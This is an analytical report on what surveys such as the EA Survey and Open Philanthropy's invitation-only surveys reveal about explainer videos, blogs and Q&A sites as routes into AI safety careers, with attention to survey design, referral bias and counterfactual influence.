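# What surveys show about explainer media as a route into AI safety careers

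## What the surveys ask and which media are in question

AI safety is research, policy and support work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Some people in the field say they first learned about the danger from a video, a blog post or a website. Explainer media are the free videos, illustrated blog posts and question-and-answer sites that explain the risk to people outside the field. People who fund or make this material have reason to ask whether it brings people into AI safety work, and how to tell.

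More money now depends on the answer. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had funded 30 projects by the spring of 2026 through a year-old digital media programme. The programme's application form gives a planned budget of $100,000 a month. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, pays established creators instead. One such collaboration drew 1.6 million views, while all the videos on ControlAI's own channel drew just over 8,000 across 2025 and 2026. These groups mostly want the public to know about the danger, so views are close to what they are paying for, but a funder who wants more researchers needs some of the viewers to become researchers.

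In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (September 2025), Chen and Abramovitch compared channels from a funder's point of view. Both work with Manifund, a platform that funds such projects. They multiplied a channel's views by the length of its videos and by the share of each video that people watch, which they took to be a third where the creator supplied no figure. They then weighted the result by how much the audience matters, how well the message gets across, and how much the funder agrees with it. They estimated that a dollar spent on a good channel buys 150 to 300 "quality-adjusted viewer-minutes", against about 24 for a Super Bowl advertisement. The inputs are shaky, and one maker of short videos replied that correct figures would raise their score from 18 to 389.

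Careers affect this calculation only through the audience weight. Chen and Abramovitch set that weight much higher for one YouTuber, Robert Miles, partly because a few people told them that his videos had contributed to their AI safety careers. So although the calculation uses view counts, its treatment of careers depends on what people remember about their own lives. Surveys collect the same kind of evidence from more people, using fixed questions.

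### The media and the people who run the surveys

Miles has explained technical AI safety research on YouTube for about ten years, first as a guest on the computer science channel Computerphile and then on his own channel. Rational Animations makes narrated cartoons about AI risk and related ideas, and told Abramovitch that it had received about $4.4 million in grants. AI in Context, a newer channel of longer, documentary-style films, belongs to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives free career advice. 80,000 Hours put the cost of a single video at $126,000, including staff time. Tim Urban writes long essays, illustrated with stick figures, on the blog Wait But Why. People still mention his two-part 2015 post on superintelligent AI when they describe how they heard about the subject. AISafety.info grew out of a project that Miles started, and offers short written answers to newcomers' common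 questions and objections.

Three organisations supply most of the survey evidence, and none of them set out to sample AI safety researchers specifically. Rethink Priorities regularly surveys the community around effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Many AI safety workers came from this movement. The latest edition with published results is the *EA Survey 2024*. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports roughly 1,850 respondents for one part of it. 80,000 Hours surveys its own users. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving, surveyed people by invitation in 2020 and 2023.

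Two of these three have a stake in the answer. 80,000 Hours makes explainer videos, and by Abramovitch's count Open Philanthropy had given Rational Animations nearly $2.8 million. Their stake is a reason to look closely at who received the questionnaire and how the questions were worded, but not to discard their figures, since hardly anyone without a stake would pay for such a survey.

### Four events on the way into the field

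"Getting into AI safety" covers at least four events: first hearing of AI risk, coming to take it seriously, deciding to work on it, and getting a job. Surveys often merge these events, though they can happen years apart and have different causes.

Nadia is an invented example. In 2016, while still at school, she reads Urban's essay on Wait But Why, enjoys it and forgets about it. Five years later, as a computer science student, she watches a dozen of Miles's videos and comes away thinking the problem is real. In 2023 she joins a reading group run by her university's effective altruism society, and first hears of effective altruism there. The group does not change her plan to work at a bank, but a call with an adviser at 80,000 Hours does. In 2025 her supervisor on a research fellowship recommends her for a post, and she gets it.

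Surveyors use two main types of question to find out how people came to AI safety. A first-contact question asks where the respondent first heard of an idea or a community, and usually allows one answer. An importance question asks which sources mattered to the respondent's involvement or career, and usually allows any number.

| Question put to Nadia | Her answer |
|---|---|
| Where did you first hear about AI risk? (one answer) | Wait But Why |
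| Where did you first hear about effective altruism? (one answer) | University group |
| Which sources were important for your career in AI safety? (any number) | Miles's videos, university group, 80,000 Hours, fellowship |

Urban's essay is the only source credited in the top row, and it is not credited in any other row. Miles's videos changed her mind, but they appear only under the importance question, where they count as much as a reading group she found pleasant. A surveyor who had only the middle row would conclude that explainer media played no part in her route into AI safety.

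The middle row matters most because it is the kind of first-contact question the larger surveys have tended to use. In its user survey, 80,000 Hours asked people how they first heard of 80,000 Hours and how they first heard about effective altruism. Someone who learned about AI risk from Miles, searched for "AI safety jobs" and landed on the 80,000 Hours site could answer both questions truthfully without mentioning a video.

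The two kinds of question can produce very different results. In the 2024 EA Survey, Rethink Priorities found that 15.8% of respondents had first heard of effective altruism through 80,000 Hours. When asked which factors had been important for their getting involved, 59.2% chose it. Respondents who chose any factors on the second question chose 3.73 on average, so the percentages add up to far more than 100%, and the 59.2% is not the share of the movement that 80,000 Hours recruited. Both figures describe people in the effective altruism community, whatever cause they work on, and not AI safety specifically.

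First-contact answers look cleaner than importance answers partly because the form allows each respondent only one choice. Some respondents who chose "personal contact" explained that the contact had sent them to 80,000 Hours, which had its own box. Rethink Priorities therefore advises reading the categories as what respondents considered their main source. An organiser from EA Estonia raised the same difficulty in a comment on the results. The group finds most of its members through an introductory course, which it advertises on Facebook and which has 80,000 Hours articles on its reading list. About a third of participants come because a friend suggested it. A member recruited this way could reasonably tick Facebook, the friend, the local group or 80,000 Hours, so survey results could make any of them look like an effective route.

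Surveys are especially likely to miss explainer media in this way, because people generally get a link to a video from someone else and may remember that person rather than the video. Survey categories can also combine very different media. When Rethink Priorities reported the 2024 results, it used one category for videos other than TED talks, so it would have counted viewers of Robert Miles and Rational Animations together unless they wrote in the name.

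To cover later events, Rethink Priorities also asked respondents which factors had helped them, within the past 12 months, to have a positive impact or to make new connections. Answering in 2026, Nadia would probably name her supervisor and some colleagues. The videos she watched in 2021 fall outside that window, so a funder could not tell from their absence in her answer whether they had once mattered.

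Getting a job also depends on employers. At the end of 2025, MATS, which runs a research training programme in AI safety, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. It concluded that organisations hire very selectively because they lack senior researchers to supervise newcomers, and that this keeps promising candidates out. Suppose a classmate of Nadia's watched the same videos, made the same decision, applied to a dozen organisations and received no offers. Miles would have influenced both of them equally, but a survey of people employed in the field would reach only Nadia. The interviews are also relevant to what a funder should want from a video. If supervisors are scarce, persuading another thousand undergraduates may produce mostly disappointed applicants, at least until there are more people to train them.

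### What would have happened otherwise

Counterfactual influence is the difference a source made compared with what the person would have done without it, and it is harder to determine than the answer to either survey question. If Urban had never written about AI, Nadia would very likely have heard of the risk from someone else before 2021, and the rest of her story could have been the same. In that case the essay had almost no counterfactual influence on her career, even though it is the correct answer to the first-contact question. Without Miles's videos, she might have found a good book on the subject and reached the same view a year later, or she might be working at the bank. A year's delay is a real effect but a much smaller one than a different career, and her survey answer would be the same in both cases.

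The answer also depends on the date. In 2016, a student who missed one blog post could easily have gone years without meeting the idea again. By 2026, as The Philadelphia Inquirer describes, arguments about AI had reached mainstream politics, and a person who missed any one video had many other chances to hear the warning. If so, explainer media probably make less difference than they did to whether people hear the warning at all, and the stronger case for a new video would be that it explains the problem well enough for people to take it seriously. Survey questions about first contact are poorly suited to measuring that effect.

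### How many people work on AI safety

The surveys concern the career histories of a small group of people. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* estimates that "only a few thousand people" are focused on the most important challenges from AI. A narrower count, limited to organisations known for AI safety work, found about 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025 (two people working half-time make one), with about 600 in technical research and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023) put the number at around 400, counting only direct work against an AI-related existential catastrophe. The field has clearly grown, but the definitions differ too much to calculate a growth rate from the three figures.

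With numbers this small, view counts cannot settle whether explainer media lead people into AI safety careers. A channel that had supplied one in twenty of those 1,100 full-time equivalents would have produced about 55 careers. That would be a remarkable achievement for a YouTube channel, but view counts in the millions would not reveal it.

No complete list of AI safety workers exists, so surveys cannot draw a random sample of them. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026), a set of notes by a contractor whom MATS paid to map the field in spring 2026, illustrates why. The contractor spent several weeks looking for every organisation and estimating its headcount, mostly from public information. One person held senior positions at four organisations, because funders often become advisers or leaders of the groups they fund. The count left out contractors, including the one who made it. Non-Trivial,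 which supports young researchers in several subjects, devotes perhaps 10 to 25% of its funding and effort to AI risk, so it is unclear how many of its staff to include. Many websites turned out to be one person's weekend project.

Earlier counts had the same problem. A commenter on *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) checked the five people on the relevant page of the Leverhulme Centre, a Cambridge institute, and found that one was already counted under another institute and that another did not seem to work on safety. Searching for safety organisations also undercounts academics, because it misses the many who do research directly relevant to AI safety without using the name or belonging to an organisation that does.

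Surveyors ask the people they can reach. 80,000 Hours put a banner for its user survey on its homepage, job board and podcast page, among other places, and its team leads wrote personally to people their programmes had affected. The result is a convenience sample, and someone who visits those pages every week is far more likely to be in it than an AI safety researcher who has never opened them.

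## The EA Survey, 2014 to 2024

The EA Survey is the longest-running record of how people come to effective altruism. Its organisers have published results from eight waves, in 2014, 2015, 2017, 2018, 2019, 2020, 2022 and 2024, and each time they asked respondents where they first heard of EA. A team from two small organisations, .impact and Charity Science, ran the first wave, and Rethink Priorities runs the survey now. According to Moss, who leads its survey department, the last instalments of the 2024 results came out in October and December 2025. The team had published nothing from a newer wave by mid-2026.

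All the percentages below describe people in or around the EA community, whatever cause they work on.

### Who answers, and which questions they get

Rethink Priorities puts the EA Survey online for several weeks and asks EA organisations, newsletters, forums and local groups to share the link, rather than drawing a sample. *Please Take the EA Survey 2024* (Sleegers and Moss, 2024) invited anyone who broadly identified with effective altruism or was engaged with the community "however loosely". The main part took about ten minutes, and one respondent would win $1,000 to give to charity. The survey had 2,078 respondents, of whom 29.4% came through an email sent to them directly, 18.5% through 80,000 Hours, and 14.6% through Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, formerly called Slate Star Codex.

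Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes the EA Survey's sample as a mixture of a convenience sample and a snowball sample, in which respondents recruit other respondents. Pollsters usually correct an unrepresentative sample by weighting it. If women make up half of a country but only a third of respondents, each woman's answer counts for more. Weighting requires knowing the true make-up of the population, which nobody knows for effective altruism. Even the population's size is uncertain, as estimates of the number of active members range from about 4,700 to about 13,000.

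The figures on who takes the survey are rough. In informal polls of heavily engaged groups, between 30% and 50% of people said they had taken it, but only 19% of Giving What We Can members, who pledge part of their income to charity, appeared in the 2018 data. Someone who read a few articles and moved on is much less likely to see the link or spend ten minutes on the survey. This is a problem for studying explainer media, because many viewers of a video must be people like that.

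Neither the first-contact question nor the importance question mentions AI. The first-contact question has hardly changed. Moss's *EA Survey 2019* gives it as "Where did you first hear about Effective Altruism?", and the list of answers had 20 entries by 2022. The importance question has changed a little more. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018* asked which factors had been important in "getting you into" effective altruism or in changing what the respondent did. In later waves, the question is simply what was important for getting involved.

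The survey's list of answers affects what people report. In 2018 the list had no box for podcasts, and about 19% of the comments under "Other" mentioned one. The team added a box in 2019, and Moss found that 5.6% of all respondents ticked it. Researchers call answers chosen from a list "prompted" and answers written without one "unprompted". Unprompted mentions probably understate how common a source is, because respondents who see a box that is close enough will tick it instead of writing in their own answer.

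### First contact in 2024

In 2024, no single route dominated how respondents first heard of EA. Personal contacts accounted for 17.9%, 80,000 Hours for 15.8%, and a book, article or blog post for 12.7%. Astral Codex Ten, which the survey listed separately, accounted for 8.4%, and local or university groups for about 8%.

Video is a minor route into effective altruism. In the published comparison by gender, "video (other than a TED talk)" was the first source for 2% of men, 0.4% of women, and 5.6% of people who were non-binary or described their gender in another way. Weighting those figures by the make-up of the whole sample gives an overall share of about 1.8%, or roughly 35 people, which is far too few to compare one channel with another.

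Earlier waves show the same pattern, with even smaller numbers. In 2019, ten of the 2,137 people who answered the question wrote in YouTube under "Other". Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* found 17 such answers among 1,912 respondents, or just under 1%. Nine of the 17 named two French channels, Mr. Phi and Science4All, even though the survey was written in English, and two more named a Polish channel called Everyday Hero. The increase from 0.5% to 1.8% over five years is weak evidence of growth, because respondents had to write in YouTube themselves in the first two surveys but could tick a box for it in the third.

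Few respondents mentioned illustrated blog posts either. *EA Survey 2022*, by Sleegers and Moss, broke down the answers of 34 people who had first heard of EA through a blog. Tim Urban's Wait But Why was among the top three. Two years later 24 people named a blog, few enough that two or three of them could change the ranking. The top three were Marginal Revolution, with four mentions, and The Unit of Caring and Thing of Things, with three each.

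Despite these results, videos about AI risk may still bring people into AI safety. Nadia watched Miles's videos before she had heard of effective altruism, but she would have ticked the box for a university group.

### LessWrong, 80,000 Hours and Sam Harris

The routes that people report have changed a great deal since the first wave, when the largest by far was LessWrong, a rationality forum whose members have discussed AI risk since its early days. *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, by Hurford, Reese and colleagues, counted 255 people who had first heard of EA there, or 31.4% of the 813 who called themselves effective altruists. Rethink Priorities' later comparisons across the years put the 2014 figure at 39.1%, apparently because they leave out the 92 "Other" answers and the 68 people who skipped the question, which reduces the denominator to 653. The share fell to 12% by 2018 and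 9.6% by 2019, and it has stayed in single digits.

Some of that fall may reflect changes in how people reached the survey. In 2014 LessWrong was also the largest source of respondents. Its link brought in 288 people, about 35% of the sample, while GiveWell (a charity evaluator), Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours did not share the survey on their websites. Hurford and colleagues warned that this could have inflated LessWrong's figure. In 2022 its link brought in only 27 of more than 3,500 respondents, under 1%. That change would lower LessWrong's share in the results even if its real influence had stayed the same.

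Even so, there is decent evidence that the decline was real. When 80,000 Hours surveyed its members around 2014, LessWrong was the second most common place where they had learned about EA, so it was prominent in at least one other sample. Rethink Priorities also sorted the 2018 respondents by the year they first heard of EA, which avoids comparing samples recruited through different websites. The number of people coming from LessWrong had fallen since 2015, while the numbers from most other sources were still growing.

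By contrast, 80,000 Hours became a more common first contact with EA. Between 3% and 5% of respondents named it in 2014 and 2015, then 8% in 2018, 9.6% in 2019, 12.8% in 2020, 13.5% in 2022 and 15.8% in 2024. Among the most recent joiners in the 2024 sample, the figure was 24.6%. Its share on the importance question rose from about 20% to 59.2% over the same ten years.

Figures for a single year's newcomers are unreliable, though. In the 2018 survey, 25% of the people who had found EA that year said they found it through 80,000 Hours. Moss put the figure at 17% among respondents to the 2019 survey who had found EA in 2018. The 2018 survey ran partway through the year, so it caught fewer of that year's newcomers, and different people answered the second time. Some newcomers may also have left EA between the surveys. An eight-point gap between two measurements of the same group is a reason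 to be cautious about small changes from one wave to the next.

The share of people who first heard of EA on a podcast rose quickly and then fell, and much of the rise came from Sam Harris. He hosts *Making Sense*, a popular podcast, and had the philosopher Will MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, on as a guest. Of the 115 people who commented on the podcast that introduced them to EA in 2019, 63% mentioned MacAskill and 59% mentioned Harris. Among people who got involved in 2020, 15.2% had first heard of EA on a podcast, and Rethink Priorities again attributed 59% of these to Harris. If those comments are typical, about one in eleven of that year's newcomers first heard of EA on Harris's show.

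In the discussion of the *EA Survey 2022*, a member of staff at Giving What We Can said that Harris had taken the organisation's pledge for companies and talked about it on the podcast, after a lot of work behind the scenes by Giving What We Can. Listeners who joined as a result ticked "podcast", so they were not counted in Giving What We Can's own first-contact share, which was falling during these years.

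Harris's listeners were also unusually male. Of those who gave their gender in 2022, 125 were men and 19 were women. By 2024 Harris still accounted for half of the 136 people who had first heard of EA on a podcast, but podcasts had become less common as a first contact among the newest members. An effect of this size can appear and fade within a few years, and an average across podcasts would be a poor guide to what another podcast could achieve.

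The Harris case is probably the best evidence in these surveys that free media can bring in a lot of people, but it concerns a guest appearance on an established show. Only 1% of the podcast comments in 2019 mentioned 80,000 Hours' own podcast. Some of its listeners will have ticked the "80,000 Hours" box instead, but few people who ticked that box mentioned the podcast either. Moss thought the podcast might matter more to people who already knew about EA, and many respondents mentioned it when a later question asked what had kept them involved.

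### Removing the people a source sent

80,000 Hours sends many respondents to the survey and is also one of the answers to the question of how they found EA. People who open the survey from its newsletter are more likely than average to have found EA through 80,000 Hours. This is referral bias, the distortion that arises when an organisation's own audience answers a survey about it.

Rethink Priorities tests for it by recalculating the percentages without respondents who used the 80,000 Hours link. The researchers can tell where most respondents came from because each organisation that shares the survey gets its own link. In 2024 they repeated the test, this time excluding respondents who came from Astral Codex Ten.

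| Result in 2024 | All respondents | Without people who used that source's link |
|---|---|---|
| First heard of EA through 80,000 Hours | 15.8% | 11.5% |
| 80,000 Hours was important for getting involved | 59.2% | 53.2% |
| First heard of EA through Astral Codex Ten | 8.4% | 4.6% |
| Astral Codex Ten was important for getting involved | 25.4% | 16.8% |

80,000 Hours drops from second to third place on the first-contact question but stays first on the importance question. Astral Codex Ten loses nearly half its first-contact share.

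Respondents who came through the 80,000 Hours link made up 18.5% of the sample. Removing them lowers the share who first heard of EA through 80,000 Hours from 15.8% to 11.5%, which implies that about 35% of them first heard of it that way, three times the rate among everyone else. The equivalent figure for the importance question is about 86%. Including them therefore biases the results, but around two-thirds of them first heard of EA somewhere else.

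The lower figures are not better estimates, because excluding everyone who found the survey through 80,000 Hours removes genuine cases along with the surplus. People who discovered effective altruism through 80,000 Hours tend to keep reading it, so they are likely to find the survey there. When Rethink Priorities first ran the check, in 2020, it called the method "an extreme over-correction". If the only problem were that 80,000 Hours promoted the survey harder than other organisations did, the true figure would probably be between 11.5% and 15.8%.

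The check is more useful for judging the trend. In 2020, 25% of respondents came through the 80,000 Hours link, and excluding them cut 80,000 Hours' first-contact share from 12.8% to about 8%. In 2024, a smaller part of the sample came through the link, but the share after excluding those respondents was higher, at 11.5%. Heavier promotion of the survey by 80,000 Hours therefore cannot explain the growth between 2020 and 2024.

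Other distortions remain after the deletion. The largest group in 2024 came through direct emails, which in 2022 at least went to previous participants. Anyone who took the survey through an 80,000 Hours link in 2020 and returned through an email would stay in the sample. The links are also an imperfect guide to how people found the survey. In 2014, only 45.1% of the people who used the LessWrong link told Hurford and colleagues that they had found the survey on LessWrong. The rest may have got the link from a friend or seen it in several places.

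Excluding the Astral Codex Ten readers also changed the other results. The proportion who called GiveWell important fell from 34.2% to 31.5%, and the proportion who called an EA group important rose from 30.6% to 33.4%. The blog's readers are less likely to have joined a group, and nobody knows how many of them a fair sample would contain.

The more serious problem for explainer media is that removing groups of respondents cannot show how people the survey missed would have answered. No YouTube channel is named among the sources of respondents in 2022. Readers of 80,000 Hours saw an invitation on a site they already used, whereas viewers of Miles or Rational Animations had to come across the survey somewhere else. If referral bias inflates the figure for 80,000 Hours, it probably also lowers the figure for video, though by how much is unknown.

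In 2014, Hurford and colleagues tried to reach people who had not volunteered by writing to 200 randomly chosen members of the main EA Facebook group and offering each a chance to win $250. Only 28 took the survey. Their answers did not differ significantly from those of the Facebook members who had volunteered, but the sample was so small that even a difference of nearly 20 percentage points in the proportion of students was not significant.

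### Active and passive outreach

Rethink Priorities sorted 1,196 written answers from 2024 by whether people found EA because somebody tried to reach them. It found active outreach in 373 answers (31.2%), meaning deliberate promotion such as advertisements, EA groups, talks, and podcast appearances by well-known members. Another 287 (24%) involved passive outreach, where people came across something EA members had made without anyone promoting it to them, for example by searching for "effective careers" and finding a website. The remaining 44.8% involved neither, and included people who read about EA in an ordinary newspaper or heard of it from a friend.

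Rethink Priorities acknowledges that the coding depends on judgement, because many answers were vague or described several steps. The same video could fall under any of the three headings. Someone who watched it because an EA organisation had paid to promote it would count as active outreach. Someone who found it by searching for "is AI dangerous" would count as passive, and someone whose flatmate sent the link could easily count as neither. The third viewer would never have heard the argument without the video, so the 44.8% does not measure how many people would have joined if nobody had made any material.

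Many people find 80,000 Hours passively. In the *EA Survey 2022*, the largest group of respondents who first encountered EA through 80,000 Hours described searching for something like "ethical careers", and few mentioned advertising. Some of those who searched may have clicked a paid Google result without noticing or remembering that it was an ad. In the 2024 data, about half of the recruitment through 80,000 Hours was passive.

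This is a point in favour of AISafety.info and similar sites, which answer questions that people type into a search engine. But it is only an analogy, because someone looking for an ethical career has already decided to change something, while someone who wants to know whether AI is dangerous may just be curious.

### From effective altruism to AI safety

Rethink Priorities' earlier analyses suggest that about 60% of longtermists previously prioritized a different cause. Longtermists prioritize the long-run future, and reducing the risk from AI is one of their main concerns. A person might read Peter Singer's *The Life You Can Save* in 2015, give money to malaria charities for several years, and start to worry about AI after watching a series of videos in 2021. The survey would record this person under "book", however important the videos had been.

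The respondents are a mixed group. In 2014, 579 of them supported work on poverty and 332 supported work on risks from AI, with many choosing both. Ballan reports that at least half of those who answered in 2024 wanted significant resources for each of the causes on the list, including climate change and mental health. Only 28.7% of the 2024 respondents said that their main way of doing good was to work full time on any important cause. AI safety workers must therefore be a fairly small part of the sample, and their route into EA may differ from other respondents'.

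Part of this problem would be easy to fix. Moss has told people who run EA projects that the team can often produce a custom analysis within a day. A funder could ask how respondents who rank AI first and work on it full time first heard of effective altruism. The answers would still be about effective altruism, but they would come from people who work on AI. Open Philanthropy chose whom to invite to its own survey and later compared its results with the EA Survey's.

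An answer of "80,000 Hours" is also hard to use because it could mean an article, the podcast, the job board, a call with an adviser or a film. Moss read the comments of 92 people who had ticked its box in 2019. Of these, 23% had found it through their own search, 17% had heard about it from someone they knew, and 8% mentioned a local group. Five had come from Wait But Why, which means explainer media introduced them, but the headline figures count them under 80,000 Hours. There may have been others, since the comments cover under half of the people who ticked the box. 80,000 Hours' surveys of its own users are a better source on the separate effects of its programmes.

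The same answer will also mean something different in the next wave. 80,000 Hours decided in 2025 to concentrate on helping people make the arrival of very capable AI go well. Moss guessed that the number of people first hearing about EA through it would fall by less than 30%, partly because many people find it by searching and would continue to. A commenter was less hopeful, noting that people with no interest in AI might see the new front page and leave. If the commenter is right, fewer people will stay, but those who do will be more likely to care about AI. 80,000 Hours could then make up a smaller share of answers in the EA Survey while contributing more to AI safety.

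## Open Philanthropy's invitation-only surveys of 2020 and 2023

In 2020 and 2023, Open Philanthropy sent long questionnaires to individually chosen people it expected to do a lot of good in their careers, and asked what had put them on that path. Both samples are far smaller than the EA Survey's, but AI risk was one of the main things respondents worked on, so their answers are closer to the career histories of AI safety workers.

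### Who answered in 2020

According to Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways*, Open Philanthropy ran the 2020 survey to improve its grantmaking by learning which of the projects that bring people into longtermist work had made a difference. It asked well-connected advisers in technical AI safety, biosecurity, community-building and several other fields to recommend people. The rough test was whether the adviser would give up a one-off $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation rather than lose the person from the field for good. Some of the advisers worked at organisations that the questionnaire asked about.

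Of the 242 people invited, 217 took part, about 90%. Each received $200 for a survey that probably took three hours. Because so few people declined, the bias comes almost entirely from the invitation list. Advisers tend to know people who attend the same conferences and work in the same offices, so someone who learned about AI risk from YouTube and then worked on it quietly in a university department was less likely to be invited.

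Rose (2021), in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, reports that 39% of respondents had a doctorate or were working towards one, and 61% had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities. They worked on AI, biosecurity, government policy, research into priorities and growing the EA movement, though Rose could not assign many of them to a field because they were young and undecided. The 2020 percentages below therefore describe people who were doing or considering longtermist work and whom a funder and its advisers rated highly, not only AI safety researchers.

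Open Philanthropy also gave each respondent a weight, its best guess at how much good the person's career would do. Two people with a weight of 20 counted as much as one with a weight of 40. Most weights were below 100 and a few were much larger, so a handful of people could change a weighted result. OpenAI, for example, did much better in the weighted figures, because its employees tended to have high weights and to say that their employer had helped them.

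### Four ways to divide the credit

In open questions at the start of the questionnaire, respondents listed anything since their early teens that had raised their expected positive impact above that of people with similar abilities and backgrounds, then picked the four factors that had mattered most. This produced 867 answers, ranging from "medical school" to conversations with a named friend. A source's score on this first measure was its share of all answers. If one answer covered two sources, Open Philanthropy split the point, so a call with an 80,000 Hours adviser usually counted half for 80,000 Hours and half for the adviser.

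A second measure, based on the same free-text answers, was the percentage of respondents who mentioned a source at all. It gave a vaguely remembered blog post the same weight as a life-changing fellowship.

For the third measure, respondents rated a list of 34 organisations, works and discussion groups. Open Philanthropy turned the ratings into "impact points":

| Rating | Points |
|---|---|
| Helped a lot (at most three sources) | +10 |
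| Helped | +3 |
| Slightly helped | +1 |
| Neutral, or no significant contact | 0 |
| Slightly hindered | -1 |
| Hindered | -3 |
| Hindered a lot (at most three sources) | -10 |

Respondents could tick more than one rating for a source, in which case Open Philanthropy averaged them. In its example, a respondent who ticks both "slightly hindered" and "helped" gives the source (-1 + 3)/2 = 1 point. A source's final score was its points divided by the total points for all sources. For the weighted version, Open Philanthropy first multiplied each rating by the respondent's weight.

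The weights of 1, 3 and 10 affect how explainer media scores. A video that slightly helped ten people scores the same as a workshop that helped one person a lot. If Open Philanthropy had used 1, 2 and 3 instead, sources that slightly helped many people would have scored higher relative to other sources. The choice of scale is a judgment, since no fact about careers determines which one is right.

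Finally, respondents chose from the list up to three sources that had helped them most. The fourth measure was each source's share of those answers.

Respondents' answers to the open questions did not match their answers to the list very well. Open Philanthropy came first or second when respondents worked from the list, but 13th or 15th when they wrote their own answers. Local and student EA groups came first or tied for first in the written answers, but only fourth or seventh from the list. According to *80,000 Hours spin out announcement and fundraising*, 80,000 Hours was the factor that respondents named fourth most often in their top four, and the second most influential on the list. In a sample of 50 respondents, about a fifth contradicted themselves by naming one source among their top four factors and later ranking a different one above it.

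Open Philanthropy suspected that some people, when asked whether an organisation had helped them, answered based on whether they liked it. But a list can also remind people of something they had forgotten. Open Philanthropy recommended giving the four measures about equal weight.

### The share that went to content

Rose reports that, among the 34 listed sources, organisations received 60 to 70% of the credit, content 20 to 30%, and discussion platforms, including local groups, 10 to 20%, depending on the measure. Only the top-four question allows direct contact with particular people to be added as a fourth category. The split is then roughly 40% for organisations, 30% for people, 15% for content and 10% for groups and platforms.

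Even 15% overstates how often content appeared in people's accounts, because it is a share of only those answers that named a specific person, organisation, work or platform. About 38% of the 867 answers did so. The others were things like a supportive family, an altruistic temperament or "the EA community". Content therefore made up just under 6% of all answers, or about 50.

The "content" category mostly meant writing. Open Philanthropy described it as books, articles, blogs and other pieces of content, and the works of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Peter Singer did best across its measures. Bostrom is a philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* brought AI risk to a wide audience in 2014, and Yudkowsky has written about the danger since the early 2000s, much of it on LessWrong. Rose singles out ten sources as the most important, in two tiers, and none is a video channel.

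Open Philanthropy kept the lower scores private, partly to spare the organisations at the bottom, so a video channel may have been on the list and scored badly. If no channel was listed, respondents could still have written one in, but the open answers showed no unlisted source that mattered to many people. Wait But Why came closest, and it was important to only a few. In either case, video is unlikely to have been a major influence on this group by 2020.

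The wording may have slightly reduced how often respondents mentioned videos. In the open section, Open Philanthropy gave "a particular book/blog/article" as an example of something that might have mattered in a respondent's teens, and did not mention videos. But people who had spent three hours on the questionnaire would probably have remembered a channel that changed their career.

### First contact, mostly before 2016

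Open Philanthropy asked two further open-ended questions: how respondents had come to this work, and how they first learned about "EA/EA-adjacent ideas". It defined those ideas broadly enough to include reducing global catastrophic risks and parts of the rationalist movement, so someone who had read about superintelligence but had never heard of effective altruism could count as having encountered them. This makes the second question more useful here than the EA Survey's, though it still does not separate AI risk from the other ideas.

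The coders gave each respondent up to three labels, and about 15% of respondents needed more than one. Personal contact was the most common source, but the coders used that label sparingly. If a friend said in passing that a respondent might like *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a free online novel by Yudkowsky, and the respondent read it all and ended up on LessWrong, the coders credited the novel. About 36% of first contacts involved someone the respondent knew, but that person was central enough for the label in only about 26%.

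This rule favours explainer media. If a friend passed on a video, the coders would probably have credited the video, whereas an EA Survey respondent might tick "personal contact". This could explain some of the difference between the two surveys.

Wait But Why is the closest thing to explainer media among the first contacts. About half as many people credited it with introducing them to the ideas as credited Giving What We Can, and Open Philanthropy found this surprisingly effective for one blog. However, only some of these respondents had read Urban's post on superintelligence, which is explainer media about AI risk. Others had read his post on choosing a career, which links to 80,000 Hours.

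The numbers are also very small. In a random sample of 217, nine people make up about 4%, and the usual margin of error would run from about 2% to 8%. If an essay and a charity differed by only a few in the number of people they introduced, they could easily have ranked in the opposite order in another sample.

The more important limit is that the survey captured older influences than intended. Open Philanthropy wanted people whose careers had come to look more promising since mid-2017, hoping to capture recent influences, but the median respondent had first encountered the ideas in 2015. Respondents seem to have taken two to four years to become well enough known for an adviser to suggest them. Rose thinks that most of the influences in the survey date from 2015 to 2018.

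This delay seems to have lowered the figure for podcasts. Only about 2% of Open Philanthropy's respondents had first met the ideas through a podcast, against about 7% in the 2020 EA Survey, which included more listeners who had arrived during the recent podcast boom. Among EA Survey respondents who got involved before 2017, the figure was 3%, so most of the gap seems to come from when people arrived, and very little from the kind of people Open Philanthropy invited. For the same reason, a YouTube channel that began to attract students in 2019 would barely have shown up in the 2020 results.

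The data on age are a better argument for free media. On average, respondents first heard the ideas at 20 but thought 16 would have been the best age to hear them. Many wished they had known about them before choosing a degree. A video can reach 16-year-olds, whom university groups cannot. However, the respondents were people who had benefited from the ideas, so they were likely to wish they had found them sooner.

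### The 2023 survey

Open Philanthropy repeated the survey in 2023, but the main results became public only when Asya Bergal, who works on its team that makes grants for field-building, published *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026). The sample included employees of AI companies, staff of technical and policy organisations, and promising people at an early stage. All of them were either working on global catastrophic risks or fairly likely to do so. These risks include pandemics as well as AI, so this is again a wider population than AI safety workers.

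Respondents named the four influences that had mattered most to their current career path, without a list to choose from. The table gives the four most common answers and every individual author or blog that Bergal lists.

| Influence | People (of 329) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
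| Will MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Peter Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Toby Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Scott Alexander's writing | 9 | 3% |
| Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky's blog | 5 | 2% |

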